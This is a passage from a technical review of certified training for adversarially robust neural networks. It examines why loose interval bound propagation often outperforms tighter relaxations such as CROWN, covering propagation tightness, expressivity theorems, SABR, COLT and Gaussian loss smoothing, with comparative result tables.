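The average of two valid upper bounds is itself valid. The weight β starts at 1 and falls to 0 as the radius grows. Lee and colleagues compare the verified errors for their deeper CIFAR-10 network:

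| Radius | CROWN-IBP bound throughout | Moving to IBP | IBP throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 46.22% | 52.26% | 55.48% |
| 8/255 | 73.34% | 66.94% | 70.86% |

Switching to IBP lowers the verified error by 6.4 points at the large radius and raises it by 6.0 points at the small one. Lee and colleagues infer that smoothness matters more at large radii and tightness more at small ones. However, some of the 6.4-point drop may come from different training recipes, because the 73.34% is from Lee and colleagues' own run and the 66.94% is from *Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks*, which introduced the method.

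Jovanović and colleagues ran both versions themselves, which is fairer than comparing figures across papers. At large radii, moving to IBP raised certified accuracy in all six of their settings, by between 1.8 and 11.2 points. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, it rose from 24.3% to 30.3%. The drop in certified accuracy at small radii is less general. On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST at radius 0.1, moving to IBP still helped on both networks, by 0.6 to 3.1 points.

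According to Lee and colleagues, the CROWN-IBP paper argues that the schedule works because early training with the tighter bound provides good initial weights for the later IBP phase. Lee and colleagues themselves argue that it works because the gradual move to IBP makes the loss smoother before the network can overfit to small radii.

Both explanations can be true, since they concern different comparisons. Good initial weights would explain why the schedule beats training with IBP throughout, because the two runs start differently but end with the same loss. Smoothness would explain why the schedule beats training with the CROWN-IBP bound throughout, because those runs start the same way but end with different losses. Neither explains by itself why the schedule does worse than the tighter bound at 2/255 on CIFAR-10, where the advantage of ending with a tight bound apparently outweighs the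 benefit of a smoother loss.

In a control experiment, Jovanović and colleagues repeated the MNIST runs at radius 0.3 with random initial weights from a scheme designed for IBP. On the dense network, IBP certified 67.6% of the test images and CROWN-IBP certified 77.7%. On the convolutional network, the two were nearly level, at 85.8% and 86.5%. So on the dense network, better random weights did not make up for the lack of an early phase with the tighter bound. This is compatible with the argument about initial weights, because a network trained for many epochs on a tight bound differs from any random starting point.

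## Explanations from regularisation, adaptation and expressivity

Continuity, sensitivity and smoothness concern how an optimiser changes the weights during training. Other explanations concern the resulting networks. They cover how strongly a certified loss shrinks the weights, how much training tightens the bound it uses, and which functions a network can compute while a relaxation still bounds it accurately.

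### Over-regularisation

Wong and colleagues attributed the weak results of their dual bound at 8/255 to a term that works like a weight penalty and grows with the radius. *Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks* extended this explanation to linear relaxations in general. Jovanović and colleagues list it as a conjecture that had not been investigated further. It explains the paradox only if linear relaxations penalise weights heavily at large radii and IBP penalises them less.

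The second premise fails in the simplest case. Without ReLUs, a network is just a product of weight matrices, and a linear relaxation bounds it exactly. Writing **1** for a vector of ones, the half-widths of the output intervals under the exact bound and under IBP are

$$\varepsilon\,|W_L \cdots W_1|\,\mathbf{1} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \varepsilon\,|W_L| \cdots |W_1|\,\mathbf{1}.$$

The second is never smaller than the first, so at the same weights IBP adds at least as large a penalty. IBP also greatly reduces accuracy in practice. *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* (Mao, Müller and colleagues, 2023) reports that a four-layer CIFAR-10 network reached a clean accuracy at 8/255 of 69.3% with PGD training and 42.2% with IBP.

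If clean accuracy is a rough guide to how strongly a method regularises, then whether IBP or DeepZ regularises more depends on the radius. On the dense MNIST network of Jovanović and colleagues, clean accuracy at radius 0.1 was 98.3% with DeepZ training and 94.8% with IBP. At radius 0.3, it was 87.4% with DeepZ and 88.7% with IBP. Part of the gap at 0.1 arises because the best IBP network for that radius was trained at 0.2.

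The tuned settings in the same study are a more direct test. If training already shrinks a network's weights too much, an extra penalty on the weights should not help. Jovanović and colleagues tuned a penalty on the sum of absolute weights for each relaxation on MNIST. CROWN did best without the penalty on both networks at all three radii, as the conjecture predicts, but DeepZ, which gives the same bounds as Wong and colleagues' method, did best with it in every case. On the convolutional network at radius 0.3, where DeepZ does much worse than IBP, its best penalty was ten times as strong as IBP's. The penalty was only one of several settings tuned together, but this result is hard to reconcile with the idea that DeepZ fails because it shrinks the weights too much.

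Over-regularisation plausibly explains why certified training lowers clean accuracy, but not why the loosest bound, which should regularise most, often gives the best certified accuracy.

### Propagation tightness

The two half-widths above also show when IBP loses nothing. Mao and colleagues call their ratio propagation tightness. For output i of a network without ReLUs, it is

$$\tau_i = \frac{\big(|W_L \cdots W_1|\,\mathbf{1}\big)_i}{\big(|W_L| \cdots |W_1|\,\mathbf{1}\big)_i}.$$

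Propagation tightness is 1 when the IBP interval is exact and near 0 when the interval is far too wide. It compares several networks under the IBP relaxation, unlike the areas under the certification curves in an earlier section, which compared several relaxations on one network.

Without its ReLUs, the toy network computes (a + b) + (a − b) = 2a and (a + b) − (a − b) = 2b. The exact half-width of each output is 2 and IBP gives 4, so τ = ½. IBP loses precision because b reaches the first output along two paths with opposite signs. Its contributions cancel in the network, but IBP adds their half-widths.

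For two layers, IBP is exact on every box if and only if all paths from a given input to a given output have the same sign. If no weight is zero, every output must therefore respond to the inputs with the same pattern of signs, or with that pattern with every sign flipped. This leaves only 2d − 1 of the d² signs in a d × d product matrix free to choose, or 799 of 160,000 when d = 400.

For ReLU networks, Mao and colleagues compute the ratio locally, using a box so small that no ReLU is unstable and leaving out the weights of inactive neurons. On a small MNIST network, this local value was within 0.5% of the exact ratio for radii up to 0.05, and within 2.2% at 0.1.

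Before training, tightness is very low. The weights are random, so the paths have random signs. A sum of n such terms grows like √n, while the sum of their absolute values grows like n. For a two-layer linear network with n hidden neurons and Gaussian weights, the ratio of the expected half-widths is

$$\tau(n) = \frac{\sqrt{\pi}\;\Gamma\big(\tfrac{n+1}{2}\big)}{n\;\Gamma\big(\tfrac{n}{2}\big)} \approx \sqrt{\frac{\pi}{2n}},$$

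where Γ is the gamma function. With 500 hidden neurons this is 0.056. With L layers it is at most τ(n) raised to the power ⌊L/2⌋, where n is now the width of the narrowest hidden layer, so tightness falls exponentially with depth. Rescaling the random weights doesn't help, because the scale cancels in the ratio. The random network that led Wong and Kolter to reject interval bounds had a tightness below 0.002.

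Mao and colleagues prove for linear networks that, under strong conditions, lowering the extra loss that IBP adds to the ordinary loss does not reduce tightness. The ratio between corresponding entries of the exact matrix and the IBP matrix must be the same for all entries, and the exact matrix must respond less to the weights than the IBP matrix does. The version published in 2024 requires the exact matrix's relative response to be at most half that of the IBP matrix. A later revision requires a stricter limit when the matrix has large entries.

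The experiments are more convincing than the theorem. On a small CIFAR-10 network, tightness rose with the training radius, reaching 0.98, while PGD training hardly changed it. The next table shows the results for the four-layer network. COLT combines attacks with a tighter relaxation and uses no IBP bounds, while IBP-R uses them only as a weak regulariser. Their accuracies come from earlier papers.

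| Training | Radius | Tightness | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 2/255 | 0.001 | 81.2% | not given |
| COLT | 2/255 | 0.009 | 78.4% | 60.7% |
| IBP-R | 2/255 | 0.033 | 78.2% | 62.0% |
| SABR | 2/255 | 0.182 | 75.6% | 57.7% |
| IBP | 2/255 | 0.803 | 63.0% | 51.3% |
| PGD | 8/255 | 0.007 | 69.3% | not given |
| COLT | 8/255 | 0.057 | 51.7% | 26.7% |
| IBP-R | 8/255 | 0.124 | 51.4% | 27.9% |
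| SABR | 8/255 | 0.950 | 48.2% | 31.2% |
| IBP | 8/255 | 0.977 | 42.2% | 31.0% |

At both radii, clean accuracy falls as tightness rises, but the pattern for certified accuracy depends on the radius. At 2/255, IBP-R has a tightness of only 0.033, yet its certified accuracy is almost 11 points higher than IBP's. At 8/255, the two methods with a tightness of at least 0.95 have the highest certified accuracy. High tightness is unnecessary at the small radius but seems to help at the large one, which matches the radii at which the paradox appears.

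Width and depth affect this trade-off differently. Mao and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 networks of 3 to 13 layers with IBP at 2/255 and measured fit by the number of training images that IBP certified. Fit peaked at seven layers. Tightness fell up to that depth and then rose again, which they interpret as stronger regularisation in the deeper networks. When they widened a seven-layer network from half to 16 times its usual width, fit kept improving and tightness fell gradually.

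The gains on test images were small. Doubling the width at 2/255 raised certified accuracy from 55.85% to 56.18% for IBP and from 62.84% to 63.28% for SABR. At 8/255, SABR gained 0.8 points and IBP lost 0.2, although the paper reports an improvement in every setting.

### Certifying with a different relaxation

Other relaxations also shape the networks they train. Jovanović and colleagues certified each of their MNIST networks with all five relaxations. In their table, the headings for CROWN and DeepZ appear to be swapped. For the dense network trained with CROWN at 0.3, for instance, the CROWN column gives 54.3% and the DeepZ column 57.3%, but the paper's main results give 57.3% for CROWN. The networks trained with DeepZ show the same mismatch in reverse. With the headings corrected, the certified accuracies for the dense network at 0.3 are:

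| Trained with | IBP | hBox | CROWN-IBP bound | DeepZ | CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 74.0% | 74.0% | 64.5% | 3.7% | 25.5% |
| hBox | 57.0% | 57.0% | 10.8% | 2.4% | 7.1% |
| CROWN-IBP bound | 1.8% | 10.4% | 70.5% | 37.4% | 56.8% |
| DeepZ | 0.0% | 0.1% | 1.8% | 64.2% | 63.5% |
| CROWN | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 54.3% | 57.3% |

The 3.7% printed under CROWN for the IBP-trained network is thus DeepZ's result, and CROWN certifies 25.5%. Both are far below IBP's 74.0%. In the reverse case, IBP certifies nothing on the networks trained with DeepZ or CROWN.

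Training with hBox produced a network on which IBP certifies as many images as hBox does, even though hBox is more precise.

The effect is weaker at small radii. On the convolutional network trained with IBP for radius 0.1, IBP certifies 94.6%, DeepZ 92.3% and CROWN 92.9%. At radius 0.3, IBP certifies 86.8%, DeepZ 12.4% and CROWN 46.7%.

These results show why tightness on an ordinary network is a poor guide to tightness after certified training. In an ordinary network, the contributions of many paths cancel, and relaxations that track dependencies give tighter bounds by accounting for this. IBP training removes much of the cancellation, so IBP loses less precision by ignoring it. The training does not remove the errors of DeepZ and CROWN, whose slanted lower lines admit negative ReLU outputs.

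The gap between accuracy under PGD attack and certified accuracy indicates how well a relaxation fits the network trained with it, because the gap is an upper limit on the share of images that are robust but not certified. For the dense MNIST network at 0.3, this gap was 6.8 points for IBP, 8.7 for hBox, 9.4 for the CROWN-IBP bound, 13.7 for DeepZ and 14.4 for CROWN. The relaxations that were loosest on the standard-trained MNIST network left the smallest gaps. IBP also had the smallest gap on the convolutional MNIST network, SVHN and CIFAR-10, but not on either Fashion-MNIST network.

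Adaptation therefore weakens the premise of the paradox, because IBP is often fairly tight on networks trained with it, even though it is loose on networks that nobody would certify with it. But this doesn't explain why DeepZ and CROWN adapt less completely, even though they start with much tighter bounds. Training with a loose bound may push the weights harder towards values that tighten it, because more of the loss comes from looseness that training can remove. Or the optimiser may have more trouble minimising the tighter losses, for the reasons in the previous two sections.

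Networks can also be trained for tightness directly. *Relaxation-Informed Training of Neural Network Surrogate Models* (Tsay, 2026) trains small ReLU networks to replace complicated functions in optimisation problems. A solver represents each unstable ReLU with an on-off variable, and allowing that variable to take any value between 0 and 1 gives the triangle relaxation. In addition to using an ordinary regression loss, Tsay penalises wide hidden intervals, unstable ReLUs, or the gap between the relaxation and the network's output at the training points. The penalties cut solving times by up to four orders of magnitude with competitive accuracy.

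This shows that gradient training can produce networks that suit a tight relaxation. Tsay's networks predict a number over a fixed domain and have no class margins to certify, so this does not test the paradox.

### Functions that a relaxation can bound exactly

A relaxation might also fail because no network computes the desired function in a form that the relaxation can bound well. Expressivity theorems concern which functions a ReLU network can compute with exact, or nearly exact, bounds on every input box.

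Baader, Mirman and Vechev proved in *Universal Approximation with Certified Networks* (2020) that for any continuous function and any tolerance, some ReLU network approximates the function and has IBP bounds within that tolerance of the true range. This does not guarantee exact bounds. Mao and colleagues summarise a later result by Mirman, Baader and Vechev on the limits of interval arithmetic as showing that IBP cannot be precise for functions with points where they are not invertible.

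The absolute value |x| is a simple example, since it falls until x = 0 and then rises. If a network with one hidden layer computes it, each hidden neuron's contribution to the output either never falls or never rises as x grows. Let p(x) be the sum of the rising contributions and q(x) the sum of the falling ones, including any constant, so that |x| = p(x) + q(x). On an interval [s, t], IBP gives the upper bound p(t) + q(s).

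- For this to be exact on [0, 1], p(1) + q(0) must equal p(1) + q(1), so q(0) = q(1).
- For it to be exact on [−1, 0], p(0) + q(−1) must equal p(−1) + q(−1), so p(0) = p(−1).
- On [−1, 1], the IBP bound is then p(1) + q(−1) = (1 − q(0)) + (1 − p(0)) = 2, because p(0) + q(0) = 0.

The true maximum is 1. No choice of weights makes IBP exact on all three intervals, however many hidden neurons the network has.

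Slanted lines remove this obstacle. For the network max(0, x) + max(0, −x) on [−1, 1], the two upper lines are (x + 1)/2 and (1 − x)/2, which add up to 1. The triangle relaxation also keeps both outputs at or above 0, so it gives the exact range [0, 1]. It is exact for this network on every interval.

*Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* (Baader, Müller and colleagues, 2024) generalises the comparison. For functions of one variable, more advanced relaxations can bound a larger class exactly. For the same function, a more precise relaxation can also have exponentially more networks to choose from. With several inputs, however, even the triangle fails on simple functions such as max(a, b). Written as b + max(0, a − b) with a and b between 0 and 1, its upper bound is

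$$b + \tfrac12(a - b + 1) = \tfrac12(a + b + 1) \le \tfrac32,$$

while the true maximum is 1. No other ReLU network for max(a, b) makes the triangle exact on every box either.

Multi-neuron relaxations can give tighter bounds than single-neuron ones. For example, a convex set that jointly covers a, b and the ReLU output gives the exact bound of 1 on b + max(0, a − b). Mao, Zhang and Vechev have since shown that multi-neuron relaxations are still not exact for every network. But adding suitable ReLUs to a network, without changing the function it computes, can make these relaxations exact. This is impossible with single-neuron relaxations.

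All these results favour tight relaxations. IBP gives exact bounds for the fewest networks, and the networks it suits must nearly satisfy the restrictive sign condition. If expressivity decided the outcome, the triangle relaxation and those close to it should train better networks than IBP at every radius. The theorems therefore make it harder to explain why tighter relaxations often train worse networks, as does the proof that a strictly tighter relaxation, at its best weights, can always certify at least as many images as a looser one.

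The theorems have little bearing on actual training for two reasons. They require accurate bounds on every box, whereas certification needs only a positive margin on boxes around the images. They also establish that networks exist without showing whether gradient descent can find them. On the second point, Mao and colleagues cite Wang and others, who found that IBP training reaches a global optimum with high probability if the network is wide enough.

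### Smaller boxes

SABR, introduced by Müller and colleagues in *Certified Training: Small Boxes Are All You Need*, tests whether a more precise loss helps when the bounds still come from IBP. For each image, a PGD attack looks for an input with a high loss. SABR then places a box of half-width λε near that input, inside the original box, and runs IBP only on the small box. Setting λ = 1 gives ordinary IBP training, and λ = 0 gives PGD training. Kaulen and colleagues describe a further step, ReLU shrinking, which multiplies the IBP bounds by a constant below 1 before each activation.

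In the toy network, the margin 3½ − h₁ − h₂ has a true minimum of 1½, but IBP on the full box gives a lower bound of −½. An attack finds the minimum at a = 1, b = 0. With λ = ¼, the small box has a between ½ and 1 and b between −¼ and ¼. Both ReLU inputs then range from ¼ to 1¼, so IBP gives a lower bound of 1, which is much closer to the true minimum.

Here the result is also a valid bound for the full box, but this is not guaranteed in general. If the attack misses the worst input, the loss can be too low. The loss is therefore unsound, so certification after training has to use the full box.

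On the seven-layer networks of Mao and colleagues, SABR compares with IBP as follows:

| Dataset and radius | Clean, IBP | Clean, SABR | Certified, IBP | Certified, SABR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | 97.44% | 98.82% | 93.26% | 93.38% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 67.93% | 79.24% | 55.85% | 62.84% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 47.35% | 50.78% | 34.17% | 34.12% |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | 25.33% | 28.63% | 19.46% | 21.21% |

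SABR improves clean accuracy everywhere, but its large gain in certified accuracy is at 2/255 on CIFAR-10. At 8/255 the two methods have similar certified accuracy. When Mao and colleagues reduced λ at 2/255, clean and certified accuracy both rose until λ reached 0.4, where tightness fell below 0.5. At smaller λ, the networks presumably became too hard to certify. The tightness of the trained network depended largely on the size of the small box, λε, and much less on ε itself.

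IBP on the full box thus regularises more than robustness requires, at least at small radii. The results also show that a more precise estimate of the worst-case loss can help training if it is obtained without slanted lines. However, the effect of precision cannot be separated from that of the attack in these results, because a smaller λ makes the loss both more precise and more like adversarial training.

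Work from 2026 also suggests that certified losses leave some of a network's capacity unused. De Palma first trains a teacher network against attacks, then trains a student of the same architecture with a loss that mixes adversarial and IBP outputs and includes a term that pulls the student's activations before the last layer towards the teacher's. This significantly improved the trade-off between clean and certified accuracy, and the students far surpassed their teachers in certified robustness. Since the architecture stayed the same, the improvement came from better weights that training with the certified loss alone had not found.

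## Attempts to make tight relaxations trainable

If jumps, rough gradients and high sensitivity cause the paradox, removing them should let a tight relaxation train better networks than IBP. Researchers have tried several ways to remove them, from changing the linear bounds on each ReLU to averaging the loss over nearby weights. Averaging has worked best, but it clearly helps only at small perturbation radii, and IBP-based methods still reach the highest certified accuracies.

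### Redrawing the lines

Jovanović and colleagues searched systematically for better relaxations. They combined different lower and upper lines for active, inactive and unstable ReLUs and discarded every combination that failed to contain the ReLU. They also discarded a combination if another was provably tighter and no worse in continuity or sensitivity. They then added variants of the rest that switch between lines, change the lines gradually, or take their hidden intervals from IBP. They trained a dense and a convolutional network on MNIST with each relaxation, and none beat IBP.

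CROWN is an example of why repairs are difficult. Its bound jumps because the lower line of an unstable ReLU switches between slopes 0 and 1, so the obvious repair is to keep the slope constant. The table shows the effect on the two one-weight networks from the section on jumps. The first computes max(0, x + w) + 1, and the second subtracts one neuron max(0, x + w) from an identical one, with x between −1 and 1.

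| Variant | Lower line of an unstable ReLU | Other change | Largest jump |
|---|---|---|---|
| CROWN | slope 0 or 1 | none | 1, at w = 0 |
| CROWN-0 | slope 0 | none | 2, at w = 1 |
| CROWN-0-C | slope 0 | lower line l for active ReLUs | none |
| CROWN-1 | slope 1 | none | 2, at w = −1 |
| CROWN-1-C | slope 1 | lower line v for inactive ReLUs | none |

With the slope fixed at 1, the lower line is v while the ReLU is unstable and 0 once it is inactive. On the first network, the lower bound therefore jumps between −1 and 1 at w = −1, a jump twice as large as CROWN's. CROWN-1-C avoids this by keeping the line v for inactive ReLUs. Its lower bound is then still w for w < −1, although the network always outputs 1 there.

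With the slope fixed at 0, the jump occurs where the ReLU becomes active. On the second network, the bound rises from −2 to the exact value of 0 at w = 1. CROWN-0-C avoids the jump by giving active ReLUs the constant lower bound l. This drops the equation h = v, so the two neurons no longer cancel and the bound stays at −2.

In Jovanović and colleagues' experiments, CROWN-1 and CROWN-1-C both trained worse networks than CROWN, although some similar changes brought improvements.

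Lowering the sensitivity creates a similar conflict. The high degree comes from the slope λ, so one variant encloses an unstable ReLU between the lines v and v − l, which do not contain λ. These lines do not approach 0 as the ReLU becomes inactive, so the bound jumps at that point. Using the same lines for inactive ReLUs removes the jump but makes the relaxation almost useless. On the MNIST network with standard training, its area under the certification curve was 0.00, against 0.73 for IBP.

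Two other variants change CROWN's lower line gradually instead of switching it, which makes the bound continuous. One of them also takes its hidden intervals from IBP to lower the degree. Neither beat IBP, so removing CROWN's jumps was not enough on these networks.

Making a relaxation continuous can also loosen it so much that certified accuracy falls. In the experiment with artificially loosened intervals, the continuous version averaged 45.4% certified accuracy at a looseness of 3, though its results varied widely between seeds. The version with few jumps had tighter intervals and averaged 73.8%.

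### Other bounds and layer-by-layer training

Lyu and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Evaluating and Training Verifiably Robust Neural Networks*, observed that CROWN is often looser than IBP on networks trained with IBP. They proved that this cannot happen if CROWN uses suitable lines. For a ReLU, a lower slope of 0 is suitable because both lines then stay inside IBP's rectangle. This variant, CROWN-0, is therefore strictly tighter than IBP in the sense defined earlier. Like hBox, it did not train better networks than IBP despite being provably tighter.

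Lyu and colleagues also noticed that most neurons become permanently inactive during IBP training. They proposed an activation function with two bends instead of ReLU's one, which gives a neuron more ways to be stable. Jovanović and colleagues call the results competitive and see them as a sign that a relaxation with only favourable properties may exist. But the new activation changes the network as well as its bounds, so the results do not show how much a better relaxation would achieve on ordinary ReLU networks.

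*Adversarial Training and Provable Defenses* (Balunović and Vechev, 2020) kept a tight relaxation and changed the training procedure. Its method, COLT, trains the network in stages. Each stage freezes the first few layers and computes a convex set that contains everything they can output for inputs in the box. An attack searches this set for the point with the highest loss, and training adjusts the remaining layers to reduce the loss at that point. The next stage freezes one more layer.

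Within a stage, the convex set depends only on frozen weights, so it stays the same while the optimiser adjusts the later layers, and jumps in the relaxation cannot disturb the optimiser. On the four-layer CIFAR-10 network in the previous section, COLT certified 9.4 points more than IBP at 2/255 but 4.3 points less at 8/255. The training recipes differed, and training one layer at a time may have drawbacks. Even so, COLT falls behind at the large radius despite avoiding much of the optimisation problem. De Palma notes that IBP-R later matched COLT's good results at small radii.

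### Averaging the loss over nearby weights

Gaussian loss smoothing leaves the relaxation alone and changes the function that training minimises. Balauca and colleagues replace the certified loss at the weights θ with its average over random changes ξ to the weights:

$$\mathcal{L}_\sigma(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\,\sigma^2 I)}\big[\mathcal{L}(\theta + \xi)\big].$$

Each entry of ξ is an independent normal variable with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. The input box stays the same, and only the weights vary.

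Their theorem makes three claims about the smoothed loss:

- It is continuous and infinitely differentiable, provided that the original loss grows no faster than $\exp(|\theta|^{2-\delta})$ for some δ between 0 and 2.
- It is Lipschitz continuous if the weights stay within a bounded region.
- Its local optima are less sharp, where sharpness is the largest change in the loss within the neighbourhood of an optimum that contains no other.

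The growth condition is easy to meet, because the bounds of a fixed network grow at most polynomially with its weights. Differentiability follows because one can differentiate the normal density instead of the loss:

$$\nabla \mathcal{L}_\sigma(\theta) = \frac{1}{\sigma^2}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\xi\,\mathcal{L}(\theta + \xi)\big].$$

This formula needs only values of the loss, so it works even where the loss jumps.

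The loss can still be steep under the theorem, because a jump of height H becomes a slope of up to about 0.4H/σ, which is 400H when σ is 0.001. The proof of the third claim assumes that σ is small enough for the loss outside the neighbourhood to have a negligible effect.

CROWN's bound on the first one-weight network shows what smoothing does to a jump. The bound is 1 for w ≤ 0 and w for w > 0, and its average is

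$$1 + (w - 1)\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{w}{\sigma}\right) + \sigma\,\varphi\!\left(\frac{w}{\sigma}\right),$$

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution and φ is its density. With σ = 0.5, the value at w = 0 is about 0.70, between the values of 1 and 0 on either side of the jump. The derivative is

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{w}{\sigma}\right) - \frac{1}{\sigma}\,\varphi\!\left(\frac{w}{\sigma}\right).$$

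The first term is the average of the original bound's slope, which is 0 to the left of the jump and 1 to the right. The second term comes from the jump.

Smoothing helps only if σ suits the loss. Gradient descent on the unsmoothed bound got stuck at 1. With σ = 0.5, the smoothed loss has a single minimum at w ≈ 0.26, where the original loss is also 0.26. With σ = 1, the minimum moves to w ≈ −0.30, on the wrong side of the jump, where the original loss is 1.

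Balauca and colleagues saw a similar pattern when they plotted the losses of a three-layer network along one gradient direction. A poor local minimum in the CROWN loss remained after smoothing with σ = 10⁻⁶ but disappeared at 5 × 10⁻⁵. At 5 × 10⁻⁴ the loss was almost flat. In training, however, σ values between 10⁻³ and 10⁻² worked best, so a plot along one direction is evidently a poor guide to how much smoothing to use.

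### Two ways to estimate the gradient

Computing the average exactly is impossible for a real network, so Balauca and colleagues estimate its gradient from samples. Their first method is PGPE (policy gradients with parameter-based exploration), an algorithm that needs no backpropagation. Each step works as follows:

1. Draw n random changes ξ₁, …, ξₙ to the weights.
2. Compute the certified loss at θ + ξᵢ and at θ − ξᵢ for each of them.
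3. Multiply each change by the difference between its two losses and add up the results:

$$g \propto \sum_{i=1}^{n} \xi_i \big(\mathcal{L}(\theta + \xi_i) - \mathcal{L}(\theta - \xi_i)\big).$$

4. Move the weights a small distance against g.

PGPE also adjusts σ during training. It lowers σ if large changes to the weights tend to give above-average losses, and raises it if they tend to give below-average losses.

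These loss differences can reveal an improvement on the other side of a jump. In the earlier one-weight example, where training should raise the bound from its value at w = 0.1, the ordinary gradient points towards a larger w. With ξ = 0.3, PGPE compares the bound at w = 0.4, which is 0.4, with the bound at w = −0.2, which is 1. The estimate from this pair correctly points towards a smaller w. With ξ = 0.05, both weights would be on the same side of the jump, so comparing them would not reveal the improvement.

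The second method, RGS (randomised gradient smoothing), computes ordinary gradients at several randomly changed weights and averages them:

$$g = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \nabla\mathcal{L}(\theta + \xi_i).$$

Balauca and colleagues use two samples per step, so RGS takes about twice as much computation as ordinary training with the same relaxation. Unlike PGPE, RGS sets σ by a preset schedule.

RGS can point the wrong way near a jump because none of the gradients it averages accounts for the jump. In the one-weight example, its expected value is Φ(w/σ), which is only the first of the two terms in the smoothed bound's derivative. At w = 0.1 and σ = 0.5, that derivative is −0.20, but RGS gives 0.58 on average.

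Balauca and colleagues explain when this may not matter. If the loss is the sum of a continuous function and a step function, RGS optimises only the continuous part. It can still find a good minimum of the whole loss if the two have minima in similar places. With several weights, however, such a decomposition may not exist. In their example, x₁ · sign(x₂), the result of RGS depends on the starting point and the optimisation path.

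The two methods therefore test different explanations. PGPE can smooth out jumps, roughness and sharp local optima. RGS can average out changes in the gradient between jumps, but it does not follow the smoothed loss across them, so the continuity described in the theorem cannot explain any improvement in training from RGS.

### Results with PGPE

The table gives certified accuracies for Balauca and colleagues' small three-layer network, trained with ordinary gradients and with PGPE.

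| Relaxation | Training | MNIST, 0.1 | MNIST, 0.3 | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | ordinary | 91.23% | 77.23% | 37.69% | 25.72% |
| IBP | PGPE | 87.02% | 74.00% | 34.09% | 21.75% |
| hBox | ordinary | 88.18% | 57.86% | not given | not given |
| hBox | PGPE | 90.57% | 70.52% | not given | not given |
| CROWN-IBP bound | ordinary | 88.76% | 70.55% | 35.75% | 22.66% |
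| CROWN-IBP bound | PGPE | 90.23% | 71.95% | 37.51% | 21.40% |
| CROWN | ordinary | 90.04% | 66.69% | 36.72% | 22.97% |
| CROWN | PGPE | 91.53% | 74.28% | 38.95% | 22.19% |

IBP is ahead of CROWN in all four settings with ordinary gradients but behind it in all four with PGPE. This reversal is partly due to IBP losing 3.2 to 4.2 points with PGPE. CROWN gains 1.5 to 7.6 points in three settings but loses 0.8 on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, where it leads only because IBP loses more. At the two large radii, CROWN leads by less than half a point, which is too little to settle the order without repeated runs.

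When each relaxation is trained with the method that suits it, the usual pattern returns, with CROWN ahead at small radii and IBP ahead at large ones. CROWN with PGPE beats ordinary IBP training by 0.3 points on MNIST at radius 0.1 and by 1.3 points on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, but trails it by 3.0 points on MNIST at 0.3 and by 3.5 points on CIFAR-10 at 8/255.

The hBox results give the most direct evidence about the effect of jumps in the loss, since hBox has a discontinuous loss but the same low sensitivity as IBP. PGPE improves hBox by 2.4 points at the smaller MNIST radius and by 12.7 points at the larger one. This fits the prediction that jumps do more harm at large radii, but the starting weights may also have contributed.

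PGPE is so slow that Balauca and colleagues started it from adversarially trained networks, whereas the ordinary runs started from random weights drawn by a scheme designed for IBP. An adversarially trained network is a much better starting point for CROWN than for IBP, because IBP's bounds on it are far looser and IBP training therefore has to change it far more.

PGPE is badly suited to making large changes. The main experiments evaluate 256 sets of weights per step in 128 pairs, so each step explores only 128 directions in a network with more than 5,000 weights. A separate MNIST test varied the number of samples, starting from an adversarially trained network with a certified accuracy of 94.02%. Training with CROWN and PGPE raised this to 94.07% with 64 samples per step and to 94.50% with 1,024. The 1,024-sample run took 1,192 GPU hours.

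The reversal between CROWN and IBP may therefore come partly from the starting weights. Ordinary CROWN training from the same adversarially trained network would help separate the effects, but the published comparison does not include such a run. Other conditions were unfavourable to PGPE, as Balauca and colleagues point out: its training schedules were short for such a slow method, and they were unable to tune its settings.

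Because PGPE needs only loss values, it can also train with bounds that are hard to differentiate. Balauca and colleagues tried α-CROWN on an MNIST network with 1,100 weights at a radius of 0.1. They optimised the lower slopes for only one large step, which left every slope at 0 or 1. PGPE reached a certified accuracy of 85.15% with α-CROWN and 85.00% with CROWN, a negligible difference. Ordinary training reached only 68.47% with CROWN and 82.46% with IBP, so nearly all of the improvement came from changing the training method and starting weights.

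Optimised slopes don't strictly require PGPE, since Lee and colleagues' method combines them with ordinary gradients.

### Results with RGS

RGS allows a cleaner comparison because Balauca and colleagues gave it the same schedule, settings and initialisation as ordinary training. It is also fast enough for larger networks. The table shows certified accuracy at small radii, with a dash where the paper gives no result.

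| Dataset, radius | Weights | IBP | MTL-IBP | CROWN | CROWN with RGS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 1,100 | 82.46% | – | 68.47% | 82.66% |
| MNIST, 0.1 | 5,200 | 91.23% | – | 90.04% | 91.88% |
| MNIST, 0.1 | 166,000 | 95.82% | 96.25% | 95.95% | 97.15% |
| MNIST, 0.1 | 1.25 million | – | 97.17% | – | 97.61% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 6,800 | 37.69% | – | 36.72% | 41.14% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 281,000 | 45.36% | 53.81% | 53.16% | 54.91% |
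| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 1.25 million | – | 56.36% | – | 59.34% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 17.2 million | 55.99% | 63.24% | – | – |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | 1.17 million | 13.92% | 18.07% | – | 19.73% |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | 17.3 million | 19.82% | 27.73% | – | – |

RGS improves CROWN training in all five rows of the table that allow a comparison. The gain is 14.2 points on the smallest network and between 1.2 and 4.4 points on the others. CROWN with RGS also beats MTL-IBP on every network with results for both, even though MTL-IBP had the advantage of settings tuned for each network and RGS reused the settings from ordinary training.

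The share of CROWN's lead over IBP that comes from smoothing varies by network. On the CIFAR-10 network with 281,000 weights, ordinary CROWN training was 7.8 points ahead of IBP, and smoothing with RGS added 1.75 points. On the network with 6,800 weights, CROWN was one point behind IBP before smoothing and 3.5 points ahead afterwards. The contribution of smoothing is unknown for the wider networks and for Tiny ImageNet because they have no unsmoothed CROWN results.

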